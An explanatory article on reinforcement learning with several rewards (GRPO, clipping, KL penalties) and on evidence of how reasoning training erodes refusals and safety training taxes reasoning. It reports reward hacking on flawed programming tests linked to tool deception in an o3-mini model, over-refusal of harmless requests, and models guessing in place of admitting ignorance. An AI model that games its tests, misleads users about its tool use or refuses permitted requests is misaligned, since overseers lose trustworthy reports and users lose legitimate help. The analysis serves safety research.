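# Reinforcement learning on several rewards at once: training language models for safety and reasoning together

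## Background: policies, rewards and policy drift

In reinforcement learning, a language model writes responses, a procedure scores them, and an optimiser adjusts the model's weights to make responses like the high-scoring ones more probable. Developers apply it to a model that already writes fluent text, often to teach behaviour that is easier to score than to demonstrate, such as solving a competition problem or refusing to help build a weapon while still answering a chemistry student. Developers increasingly want one model to do all of this, so they train it on several scores at once. One score can then improve while another, or something that nobody scored, gets worse.

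Researchers call the model a policy, meaning a probability distribution over its possible responses to a prompt. The score a response receives is the reward. A verifiable reward comes from a fixed check, such as whether the final answer matches the known one or whether a program passes its tests. Training on such checks is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Where no fixed check exists, developers train a second network, the reward model, to produce the score. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes both kinds of reward. Its reasoning model (a model that writes out intermediate steps before its answer) learned mathematics from answer checks and safety from a reward model trained on 106,000 prompts with responses labeled "safe" or "unsafe".

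### From a score to an update

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Multiplying these probabilities along a response gives the probability of the whole response. Policy-gradient methods work directly on that number. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the general shape of the update, which for a whole response is

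$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; \Psi \,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the response, $\theta$ the model's weights and $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ the probability of that response. The gradient is the direction in which to move the weights to make $y$ more likely. The factor $\Psi$ expresses how good $y$ was: a positive value makes the response more likely and a negative value makes it less likely. Nobody has to work out which sentence made the response good, and over enough samples the helpful tokens turn up more often in the responses that the update favours.

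The raw reward could serve as $\Psi$, but the updates would be noisy. With rewards of 0 and 1 and only a few samples per prompt, the size and direction of each update would depend heavily on which responses happened to be sampled. Subtracting a baseline, such as the average reward for that prompt, removes much of this noise and leaves the expected gradient unchanged. The result is called the advantage, and it measures how much better a response did than the policy usually does on that prompt.

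### The GRPO advantage

Estimating that baseline used to require another large network. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the standard algorithm of early work on language models, trains one alongside the policy to predict the reward still to come. DeepSeek introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) to avoid the expense. For each prompt the policy samples a group of $G$ responses, and the group supplies its own baseline:

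$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Every token of response $i$ then carries the same advantage $A_i$.

Take one mathematics problem, four sampled responses and a single accuracy reward, 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Suppose only the first response is correct. The mean is 0.25. The deviations are 0.75 and three times −0.25; their squares sum to 0.75, and dividing by three and taking the root gives a standard deviation of 0.5. The correct response therefore has an advantage of 1.5 and each wrong one an advantage of −0.5. (Dividing the squares by four, the other common convention, gives 1.73 and −0.58.) Other outcomes for the same group look like this:

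| Rewards | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1.5, −0.5, −0.5, −0.5 |
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.87, 0.87, −0.87, −0.87 |
| 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, −1.5 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

In the last row the formula divides zero by zero, so implementations such as the one in *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) include a small constant to stabilise the standard deviation. The advantages are then zero, so a problem that the policy always solves or always fails contributes nothing to the reward part of the update.

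The division also gives more weight to lopsided groups. With 16 responses per problem, the number DeepSeek used for its reasoning model, a lone correct answer has an advantage of 3.75, against 0.97 for each correct answer in an even split. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* treats this as a known bias and describes a variant of GRPO that drops the standard deviation, but that variant gives less weight to hard problems on which one sample in many succeeds. Once there are several rewards, it matters more that only relative differences within the group count. Adding a bonus of 5 to all four rewards, or multiplying all of them by ten, leaves every advantage unchanged.

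### Clipping and the reference penalty

Sampling responses is expensive, and developers like to take several gradient steps on one batch. After the first step, though, the policy is no longer the one that wrote the responses, and the estimates grow stale. GRPO keeps the remedy that Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, devised for PPO, and adds a penalty for moving away from a reference model. The whole objective, which training maximises, is

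$$J(\theta)=\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\Big[\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_i,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)-\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\Big]$$

$$\rho_i=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y_i\mid x)}$$

The ratio $\rho_i$ compares the current policy with the one that produced the batch, and most implementations compute it token by token. Suppose $\varepsilon$ is 0.2, the example value in the PPO paper, and a token had probability 0.10 when the policy sampled it. If the token belongs to the correct response above, the objective increases as its probability rises to 0.12 and is flat beyond that. If it belongs to a wrong response, the objective increases as its probability falls to 0.08 and is flat below that. The clip does not apply when the probability has moved in the wrong direction. If a token from a wrong response has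 become more likely, for example, the full gradient still pushes its probability down.

Schulman and colleagues tested clipping on seven simulated robotics tasks, using policies with two 64-unit layers. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best run scores 1, clipping at 0.2 averaged 0.82, while the same objective with neither clip nor penalty averaged −0.39. This result explains why people adopted clipping, but the networks were tiny and each was trained on one reward, so it is only weak evidence of how well clipping preserves a language model's other behaviors.

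Clipping sometimes has no effect. The ratio equals 1 at the first gradient step on any batch, and *DeepSeekMath* describes a single update per batch for its 7-billion-parameter model, so clipping should never have had an effect there. For the first reinforcement-learning stage of *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek set $\varepsilon$ to 10. With that setting, a token can become eleven times as likely before it is clipped, and there is no lower limit because $1-10$ is negative. DeepSeek says it chose a high value because a low one cuts off the gradient for many tokens, but concedes that a high one may make training unstable.

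The last term of the objective rests on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_y p(y)\,\ln\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$$

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise, and swapping $p$ and $q$ generally changes its value. There are too many possible responses to sum over, so GRPO estimates the divergence from the tokens it has sampled. The estimate for each token is $u-\ln u-1$, where $u$ is the reference model's probability for the token divided by the current policy's. A token contributes 0.19 if it is twice as likely under the policy as under the reference model, and 0.31 if it is half as likely.

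This reference divergence penalizes the policy for moving away from a starting model, and the coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. DeepSeek used 0.04 for DeepSeekMath and 0.001 for its later reasoning model. For the later model, it also replaced the reference with the latest policy every 400 steps, so the penalty kept the model near a recent version of itself but let it move far from the starting model over time. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that many recipes for reasoning remove the penalty entirely.

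### Several rewards and the Pareto front

With $K$ objectives, each response has a reward vector $(r_1,\dots,r_K)$ in place of a single number. GRPO needs one advantage per response, so somewhere the vector has to become a scalar. Any rule that does this is a scalarization, and the usual one is the weighted sum

$$r = w_1r_1 + w_2r_2 + \dots + w_Kr_K$$

which *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) defines more generally as the inner product of a weight vector and a vector of values.

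Choosing weights means choosing a trade-off, and the Pareto front describes which trade-offs are worth having. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) defines a policy as being on the front if no other policy does at least as well on every objective and better on at least one. For example, three models might have average scores for accuracy and safety of (0.90, 0.50) for A, (0.50, 0.90) for B and (0.65, 0.65) for C. None of them beats another on both scores, so if these are the only candidates, all three are on the front. A fourth model at (0.60, 0.60) would not be on the front, because C is better on both.

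However, a weighted sum cannot find C. With equal weights, A and B both score 0.70 and C scores 0.65, and shifting the weights either way raises the score of A or B further. *gTLO* (2022) states that, in general, linear weighting reaches only the policies in convex regions of the front. *Reward Dimension Reduction for Scalable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025) likewise treats the policies that are optimal for some set of weights as a subset of the front.

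It is less clear how much this should worry someone training a language model. A language model is a random policy, so it could answer like A half the time and like B the other half. It would then average (0.70, 0.70), which is better than C on both scores, so mixing can in principle fill in the dents. But the model would be careless on half of its requests, and few people would call that a balance between accuracy and safety. Gradient training may also fail to find the mixture.

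Non-linear rules can favor balance between rewards, but *gTLO* points out that scoring each response and then averaging no longer gives the same result as averaging the rewards first and then scoring. Suppose the rule multiplies accuracy by safety, and the policy alternates between responses scoring (1, 0) and (0, 1). The average of the products is 0, while the product of the averages is 0.25. With a weighted sum, both orders always give the same result.

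### Two ways of mixing rewards

"Training on several rewards" covers two quite different arrangements, and *DeepSeek-R1* contains both.

One way to use several rewards is to score a single response in several ways. For mathematics and code, DeepSeek summed, with equal weight, an accuracy reward and a format reward that checks whether the reasoning sits inside designated tags. It later added a reward for keeping the reasoning in one language, equal to the share of words in the target language. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes summing the rewards and then applying GRPO to the total as the common practice.

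If four responses in a group score (1, 1), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0) on accuracy and format, their total rewards are 2, 1, 1 and 0. Their advantages within the group are then 1.22, 0, 0 and −1.22. The second response got the mathematics right, but its advantage is 0, so the reward does not push the policy toward it.

The other arrangement uses different rewards for different prompts. DeepSeek assigned each of its general prompts to either a safety dataset or a helpfulness dataset, and the dataset determined which reward model scored the responses. The helpfulness model scored only the final summary, while the safety model scored the reasoning as well. GRPO never compares a safety score with an accuracy score here, because each group contains responses to only one prompt. It computes advantages separately for a mathematics group with rewards 1, 0, 0, 0 and a safety group with rewards 1, 1,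 1, 0, as in the table above.

When each response has only one score, the rewards conflict through the weights, which all prompts share. An update that makes the model more likely to refuse a request for malware may also make it more likely to refuse a question about antivirus software. If the batch has no harmless questions of that kind, the rewards will not reflect the change. Remedies may not carry over between this setup and one where each response has several scores. For example, a better way of adding up scores has no effect when each response has only one.

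### The meanings of "policy drift"

The literature uses "policy drift" for two things. Liu, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *CPGD*, a paper about stabilising reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards, use it as the name of a quantity, the KL divergence between the old policy and the current one:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\mathrm{old}},\pi_\theta \mid x)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\ln\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}\right]$$

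"Per-update divergence" is a plainer name for this quantity and distinguishes it from the reference divergence, which the same paper calls the "reference constraint".

*COSMO-RL* (Ding, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses "policy drift" to mean a change in behaviour. Ding and colleagues train models that reason over images and text, and they warn that optimising a single objective can cause a drift that ends in over-refusal, the rejection of harmless requests, or in unsafe compliance with risky ones. Users would notice this kind of drift, and the term extends naturally to any change in the policy that the reward did not specify. Confusingly, the paper also adopts the CPGD algorithm, whose name uses the phrase in its other sense, and credits it with preventing policy drift. CPGD penalises the divergence by construction, but the claim that it prevents over-refusal is empirical and needs its own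 evidence.

The two can come apart because a divergence is an average. Suppose 1% of the prompts in a batch are harmless questions on sensitive subjects, and training raises the refusal rate on them from 5% to 50% while changing nothing else. On those prompts the divergence between the old and the new policy is

$$0.05\ln\frac{0.05}{0.50}+0.95\ln\frac{0.95}{0.50}\approx 0.49$$

and over the whole batch it is 0.005. For comparison, Schulman and colleagues tried targets between 0.003 and 0.03 for a single update of their simulated robots. The scales are not strictly comparable, but nothing about 0.005 would look alarming on a training dashboard. Averaging over tokens shrinks the figure again, since a refusal often turns on the first few words of a long response. The theory behind such limits is stricter than the practice: as Schulman and colleagues note, the guarantee involves the largest divergence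 over all states (for a language model, a state is a prompt plus the text so far), whereas the constraint that people actually impose uses the mean.

Small steps also hide the change. If the same refusal rate climbs from 5% to 50% in a hundred equal steps, no single update has a divergence above about 0.0002 on the affected prompts. The hundred divergences sum to less than 0.01, although the divergence between the first and last policies is still 0.49. A limit on per-update divergence would allow every step. A penalty on reference divergence is more likely to detect the accumulated change, provided the reference stays fixed and the batch includes the affected prompts.

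Liu and colleagues saw a related failure when they trained a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model on mathematics with rewards for accuracy and format but not safety. One comparison run penalised per-update divergence but did not use clipping. Training was stable by the usual signs, but the responses shrank to trivial outputs that earned the format reward without any reasoning.

The clip and the KL terms are computed only on text that the policy samples in training, so they don't cover prompts missing from the batch. If every prompt is a mathematics problem, the measured divergence reflects only how the model's answers to mathematics problems have changed. Its answers to dangerous requests could shift by any amount without changing that measurement.

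## Testing what reasoning-only training does to safety

A reward for correct answers can change how safe a model is, even though it does not measure safety. For example, a training set may include programming tasks that the model can solve either carefully or with a shortcut that leaks users' passwords. If the leaky programs pass the tests more often, training makes them more common. Refusals earn the least reward because they never contain the right answer.

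Safety can also change because the model uses the same weights for every prompt, so an update from an algebra problem also changes how it responds to a request for malware. No reward pushes safety in a particular direction here, and the result is hard to predict. By contrast, when safe and unsafe responses compete for the same reward, an exact formula gives the change in safety.

### The safety of the optimal policy

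Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, derive the formula from an objective with a reward and a reference penalty, which is the GRPO objective without its clip. For a single prompt, sort the possible responses into kinds $r$ (Cho and colleagues call them token paths). The reference model produces kind $r$ with probability $p_{\mathrm{ref}}(r)$. A response of that kind is correct with probability $g(r)$ and safe with probability $s(r)$. If training can change only how often each kind occurs, it is looking for the distribution $q$ that maximises

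$$F(q)=\sum_r q(r)\,g(r)-\beta\sum_r q(r)\ln\frac{q(r)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(r)}$$

Give each kind a weight that grows exponentially with its success rate, and use the weights to define a new distribution:

$$w(r)=e^{g(r)/\beta},\qquad p^*(r)=\frac{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(r)\,w(r)}{Z},\qquad Z=\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}[w]$$

Substituting $g(r)=\beta\ln w(r)$ into the objective gives

$$F(q)=\beta\ln Z-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p^*)$$

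The first term does not depend on $q$, and the second is zero only when $q=p^*$, so $p^*$ is the optimum. Its average safety is $\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}[s\,w]/\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}[w]$. Subtracting the reference model's average safety leaves a covariance:

$$\mathbb{E}_{p^*}[s]-\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}[s]=\frac{\operatorname{Cov}_{\mathrm{ref}}(s,w)}{\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}[w]}$$

Cho and colleagues state the theorem as an upper bound on the size of the change, but their proof gives this equality, including the sign. If safety and success are independent under the reference model, the covariance is zero and training leaves safety where it was, whatever the value of $\beta$. If the kinds of response that succeed more often tend to be less safe, safety falls. (A similar covariance appears when several rewards share one policy.)

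Suppose that on some prompt the reference model responds safely with probability 0.8. Its safe responses are correct 40% of the time, and its unsafe responses are correct 80% of the time. With $\beta=0.5$, the weights are $e^{0.8}\approx2.23$ for safe responses and $e^{1.6}\approx4.95$ for unsafe ones. The average weight is $0.8\times2.23+0.2\times4.95\approx2.77$, so safe responses make up $1.78/2.77\approx0.64$ of the new distribution, down from 0.80. The formula gives the same change of −0.16 when the covariance, −0.44, is divided by 2.77.

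The result depends on $\beta$ and on how finely the policy can distinguish between responses. The middle column below assumes it can only distinguish safe responses from unsafe ones, as in the example. The last column assumes it can distinguish every response from every other, so training can also separate correct responses from incorrect ones within the safe and unsafe groups.

| $\beta$ | Safe share, two kinds | Safe share, every response its own kind |
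|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| 0.5 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| 0.1 | 0.07 | 0.67 |
| 0.001 | 0.00 | 0.67 |

With a weak penalty, the two columns differ greatly. A policy that can only choose between careful and careless becomes entirely careless, while one that can pick out correct answers of either sort stops at two-thirds safe, the proportion of safe responses among the correct ones. A real network presumably falls in between, but I know of no good way to predict where from the formula alone.

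The weak-penalty rows are the relevant ones in practice, since Cho and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.0001 for their 7-billion-parameter models and 0.001 for their 32-billion-parameter one. They prove that when independence fails, the change in safety cannot exceed $\sqrt{\chi^2}$, where $\chi^2$ is the average of $(p^*/p_{\mathrm{ref}}-1)^2$ under the reference model. In the two-kind example, this bound is 0.39 at $\beta=0.5$, while the true change is 0.16. At $\beta=0.001$ the bound is 2, which is uninformative because a probability can't change by more than 1.

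### Prompts that the training data leaves out

The derivation treats each prompt separately, as if the policy were a table with an independent row for every prompt. Cho and colleagues suggest that independence holds when the reward is zero outside the target task. This is true for a table, because when every response to a harmful request earns zero, the weights are all equal and the covariance is zero.

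But a mathematics dataset doesn't contain harmful requests, so neither the reward nor the reference penalty covers them. If the policy were a table with a separate row for each prompt, training would leave the rows for harmful requests unchanged. A neural network shares parameters across prompts, so an algebra update can change its replies to harmful requests, and the theorem doesn't cover that effect. Safety benchmarks consist almost entirely of such requests, so they can neither confirm nor refute the theorem, whether refusals survive mathematics training or collapse.

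*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives a theoretical account of how training on one set of prompts affects a model's behavior on another, treating the model as choosing among solution strategies. Its theorems imply that reinforcement learning amplifies every strategy that works on the training prompts, whereas supervised fine-tuning (training the model to imitate given responses) reinforces only the strategies in the demonstrations. Reinforcement learning therefore preserves more of the original model's behavior. The analysis concerns reasoning, and it is not clear that this result helps with safety. Refusing is never a valid strategy for a mathematics problem, so if refusal counts as a strategy at all, training on mathematics would not amplify it.

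### Reinforcement learning and imitation on Qwen2.5

Cho and colleagues' experiments are therefore more informative about safety than the theorem. The team compared Qwen2.5 models before and after training. Six had gone through reinforcement learning on mathematics or code, some downloaded and some trained by the team. Two others, OpenThinker and s1.1, had learned to reason by supervised fine-tuning.

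Every model answered 1,418 prompts from five sets covering hate speech, controversial topics, physical safety, harmful questions and a broad mixture of harmful requests. One classifier graded each response from 0 (safe) to 4 (most harmful), and a second labelled it harmful or not. After reinforcement learning, the average grade fell by 0.019 and the rate of harmful responses fell by 3.2 percentage points. After supervised fine-tuning, the average grade rose by 0.83 and the rate rose by 24.8 percentage points. Cho and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards maintains safety.

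The separate runs show a less consistent pattern than their average. The harmful rates below combine the paper's results for the five sets, weighted by the number of prompts in each.

| Starting model | Training | MATH500 accuracy (%) | Harmful responses (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Mathematics, GRPO | 64.6 → 78.2 | 26.0 → 28.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Mathematics, GRPO | 63.6 → 80.2 | 59.8 → 51.0 |
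| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Mathematics, REINFORCE++ | 63.6 → 57.8 | 59.8 → 39.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Code, GRPO | not reported | 14.5 → 15.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Mathematics, GRPO | 77.2 → 76.2 | 14.5 → 16.9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Mathematics, GRPO | 81.6 → 82.2 | 9.8 → 13.8 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | OpenThinker, imitation | 81.6 → 93.2 | 9.8 → 25.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | s1.1, imitation | 81.6 → 91.6 | 9.8 → 44.1 |

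The average improvement comes entirely from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which gave harmful responses to most of the prompts before further training. The harmful rate rose slightly in all four of the other reinforcement-learning runs, by 2.4 percentage points on average. The largest rise was in the 32-billion-parameter model. On the broad mixture of 1,000 requests, its harmful rate went from 9.9% to 15.7% and its average grade from 1.09 to 1.35, both well beyond the standard errors. The grades pooled over all five sets fit Cho and colleagues' conclusion better. They barely changed on average across those four runs, mainly because the code model's grade improved by about as much as the 32-billion-parameter model's worsened.

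The statistical test cannot settle this. Its alternative hypothesis was that harm had increased, and Cho and colleagues took high p-values as evidence that safety was maintained. But a high p-value means only that the pooled data showed no sign of an increase, and those data included two runs in which harm fell by a large amount.

I think the more serious problem is that some of these models learned very little, and a model that training barely changes will keep most of its behavior, including its safety. Cho and colleagues trained the 7-billion and 32-billion-parameter Instruct models on mathematics themselves, and both gained almost nothing on MATH500. The larger one went from 13.3% to 16.7% on problems from the AIME, a competition for strong high-school students, while OpenThinker reached 60%. According to the paper's main text, the training data was GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems,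 and training stopped early, but an appendix lists the harder MATH dataset instead. The 32-billion-parameter model already solved 95.5% of GSM8K problems, so if it was trained on them, most of its groups would have been entirely correct, with every advantage equal to zero.

Qwen2.5-7B is a better test of the claim, because its MATH500 score rose by 13.6 points while its rate of harmful responses rose by 2.6 points. But it was a base model, so it didn't have the safety training that an Instruct model could lose. The paper therefore gives good evidence that imitation damaged safety much more than reinforcement learning did, but weaker evidence that a safety-trained model can gain a lot of reasoning ability through reinforcement learning without becoming less safe.

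### On-policy data

*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar comparison in which the models did learn. The researchers trained Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion parameters on one task at a time and measured the average change in performance on the others. On Countdown, a puzzle about reaching a target number by arithmetic, GRPO raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy by 60.4 points, and its average score on the other tasks rose by 0.5. Supervised fine-tuning on responses from a larger Llama model raised Countdown accuracy by only 25.5 points, and the average score on the other tasks fell by 36.4.

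Two of the five other tasks were safety benchmarks, WildJailbreak and WildGuardTest, but Chen and colleagues did not report their scores separately. The five-task average still limits how much safety the Countdown run could have lost. If both safety scores had fallen by 10 points, the other three tasks would have needed to rise by 7.5 points each to produce the reported average. That seems unlikely, but a loss of two or three points could easily go unnoticed in the average.

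Cho and colleagues attribute reinforcement learning's gentler effect to the KL penalty. However, when Chen and colleagues removed the penalty, they found about the same balance of learning and forgetting in every setting except one, Llama models trained to follow instructions. Replacing GRPO with REINFORCE, an older algorithm that does not compute an advantage, reduced learning but kept forgetting low.

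They credit on-policy data, meaning responses sampled from the current policy. Reinforcement learning raises or lowers the probability of responses the model already produces, while imitation trains it on text it might never have written. In a toy version, they represented a policy as a mixture of two bell curves, one for old knowledge and one for the new task. Imitation moved probability from the old curve to cover the new target. Reinforcement learning mostly moved the new curve toward the target and left the old one in place, although it also caused forgetting once the target was far enough away.

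Supervised fine-tuning can get some of the same benefit. Chen and colleagues found that training on responses from the original model still caused severe forgetting, but forgetting was mild or absent when they sampled fresh responses at the start of every pass through the data. So Cho and colleagues are probably wrong to credit the verifiability of the reward with protecting safety. The source of the training text explains more, though forgetting also correlates moderately with reference divergence.

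### Training runs that eroded refusals

On-policy training has weakened safety in some experiments. Liu, Fu and Ho (2026), in *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors*, trained small instruction-tuned models on reasoning alone and tracked what share of 520 harmful requests they refused. One of their two methods, EVOL-RL, applies GRPO to problems the model generates itself. After 500 steps, refusals fell from 99% to 70% in Qwen3-4B, from 99% to 75% in Gemma-2-2B and from 96% to 72% in Llama-3.2-1B. Most of the drop came in the first 200 steps.

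Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, studied Absolute-Zero, a method in which one model alternates between inventing coding tasks and solving them. Safety fell in all the Qwen2.5 models they tested, which were general and coding versions with 7 and 14 billion parameters. When they repeated the training for 200 steps on two of the 7-billion-parameter models, testing every ten steps, they saw safety decline gradually. Liu, Fu and Ho saw the same pattern when they trained their three instruction-tuned models with Absolute-Zero.

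The length of training doesn't explain the difference very well. Chen and colleagues trained for two passes over 10,000 to 13,000 examples in batches of 64 or 128, which comes to roughly 190 to 310 updates if batch size is counted in prompts. Liu, Fu and Ho's models had already lost 15 to 20 points by 200 steps. Their version of GRPO had no reference penalty, but that doesn't easily explain the difference either, since Chen and colleagues mostly trained without one too, with little loss.

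Both studies with large safety losses let the model write its own training problems, which looks like a more promising explanation to me. The problems can change as the model does, and EVOL-RL has no known answers to check against. It favours the majority answer and adds a bonus for novelty, so its rewards are not quite verifiable. The studies also measure safety differently. A count of refusals falls whenever a model stops declining, even if its reply is useless to an attacker, whereas a classifier of harmful responses may not flag that reply. Nobody has yet varied these factors one at a time and measured the effect on safety.

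Liu, Fu and Ho have evidence about the mechanism. They used an interpretability tool to split the models' internal activity into features and identified the ones that drive refusals, fewer than 2% of the total. Setting these features to zero in the Llama model cut the refusal rate from 96% to 49%, while rescaling random features had no consistent effect. When they penalised changes in the refusal features during reasoning training, the refusal rate stayed above 95% and reasoning improved as much as it had without the penalty.

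This is what one would expect if refusals declined as a side effect of sharing weights with reasoning. If the reasoning gains had depended on giving up refusals, protecting the refusal features should have reduced those gains. Liu, Fu and Ho also tried a safety reward model as an alternative, which slowed the decline but shrank the reasoning gains. The feature penalty may have caused some over-refusal, which rose sharply when they made the penalty too strong. At the strength they chose, they report only that the model refused fewer than 18% of harmless queries, which is still a lot if the true figure was close to 18%.

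### The "RLVR tax"

Refusing a dangerous request is a special case of declining to answer, and reinforcement learning that rewards only correct answers discourages declining in general. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of guessing an obscure date. A wrong guess and "I don't know" both earn 0, so guessing has the higher expected reward, 0.05. In a group of four responses where one guess is right, an honest "I don't know" gets an advantage of −0.5, the same as a wrong guess.

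In *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025) count this as part of the "RLVR tax", along with overconfidence, weaker instruction-following, and greater exposure to attacks and privacy leaks through long written-out reasoning. They say the tax is neither inevitable nor unique to RLVR, and they do not argue for giving up the method.

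In their own measurements on factual questions, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct left 2,492 questions unanswered, while a reasoning model of the same size trained by reinforcement learning left 63. A distilled model of that size, trained to imitate the reasoning of a stronger model, left 76. Although the two reasoning models answered far more questions, they were no more accurate on the ones that all three models attempted, where each scored about 17%.

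DeepSeek's large models show a similar drop in unanswered questions, from 480 for DeepSeek-V3 to 81 for DeepSeek-R1. Here, accuracy on shared questions rose from 27.5% to 34.6%, and the model's confidence matched its accuracy more closely. Tu and colleagues treat the comparison as evidence about reinforcement learning, but it is a poor test of reasoning-only training because DeepSeek-R1 also learned from safety and helpfulness rewards.

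On dangerous requests, Tu and colleagues rely on other people's work. Much of that work tests attacks on finished reasoning models without comparing the same model before and after reinforcement learning. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models*, conclude from a wide range of studies that reasoning models are often as vulnerable as other models or more so. This is useful to someone deciding whether to deploy a reasoning model, but it is weak evidence about reinforcement learning, because many reasoning models learned partly or wholly by imitation, which did the most damage in Cho and colleagues' experiments. A distilled model that complies with harmful requests may have lost its refusals while learning to copy another model's solutions, without any reinforcement learning.

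### When the reward itself is wrong

Everything so far assumes that the reward measures what its designers intended. But programming tests have flaws, and a model can learn to pass them without solving the task, which is a form of reward hacking. The model then repeatedly practices appearing to succeed, and the habit might spread to situations unrelated to programming.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) tests this with a model from OpenAI's o3-mini family that had learned to hack its tests during reinforcement learning. As training went on, the model became more prone to tool deception (misleading users about its use of tools), while a baseline model became less prone to it. Other researchers had already seen this behaviour in a pre-release version of o3 and suspected that reward hacking and training on outcomes alone were partly responsible.

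The baseline makes it hard to blame reinforcement learning on programming tasks itself. But the result covers only one family of models and one kind of deception, and it doesn't show whether a model that hacks its tests would also become more willing to help with a dangerous request. A KL penalty would not reliably prevent the problem. In Cho and colleagues' formula, $g$ is whatever the tests accept, so if hacked solutions pass more often than honest ones, the optimal policy gives them more weight, and a smaller $\beta$ makes the shift larger. Repairing the tests, unlike adding a KL penalty, changes $g$ itself.

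## Testing what safety-only training does to reasoning and helpfulness

When a model becomes less safe as it learns to reason, developers usually train it further on harmful requests. Safety datasets contain no mathematics problems, so any effect on reasoning again comes through shared weights. The model may get worse at solving problems, which researchers call the safety tax, and it may also refuse more harmless requests.

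### The "Safety Tax" experiment

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) named the first effect in *Safety Tax*. They started with s1.1-32B, the Qwen model that learned to reason by imitation and became much less safe in Cho and colleagues' comparison. They fine-tuned it for five epochs (passes through the data) on 1,000 harmful requests with safe responses. The data contained no reasoning problems, and the training was supervised, not reinforcement learning.

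The two datasets tested were DirectRefusal and SafeChain. Every DirectRefusal response consists of the same one-line thought, "I should not answer this question!", followed by a refusal. The SafeChain responses come from a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, which discusses the request at length before declining. The harmful score is the percentage of 1,000 test requests for which a classifier judged the response harmful. The other columns give accuracy in percent. GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions.

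| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA | MATH500 | Average | Harmful score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-32B-Instruct | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 | 40.8 | 16.7 |
| s1.1-32B | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 63.4 | 60.4 |
| s1.1-32B + SafeChain | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 56.3 | 30.8 |
| s1.1-32B + DirectRefusal | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 32.5 | 0.8 |

DirectRefusal almost eliminated harmful responses, but it left the model worse at reasoning than the Instruct model was before any reasoning training. SafeChain lowered reasoning accuracy by only 7 points, but almost a third of the model's responses were still harmful. SafeChain's ten-point drop on the AIME amounts to only three problems, since the test has 30, but accuracy also fell on the two larger tests.

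Huang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off seems unavoidable, but one of their other models doesn't fit that conclusion. On LIMO-32B, which started from the same Qwen model, SafeChain lowered GPQA accuracy by 8 points. The harmful score rose slightly, from 29.5 to 30.5, so an improvement in safety can't explain the drop in accuracy.

The harmful score is also a crude measure. One of the paper's example questions asks for the Spanish equivalent of the English "f-word", and a correct answer counts as harmful. A model may therefore score near zero partly through refusals that many users would find excessive. Huang and colleagues report no test for over-refusal.

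### Why accuracy falls

One proposed cause is that a model trained to give one-line thoughts on harmful requests may start to reason more briefly about mathematics problems too. The gap between DirectRefusal and SafeChain fits this explanation, but DirectRefusal also changed the model's safety far more, so it may have changed the model more overall. Measuring how long the models reason about mathematics after safety training would test the proposed cause directly, but Huang and colleagues do not report this.

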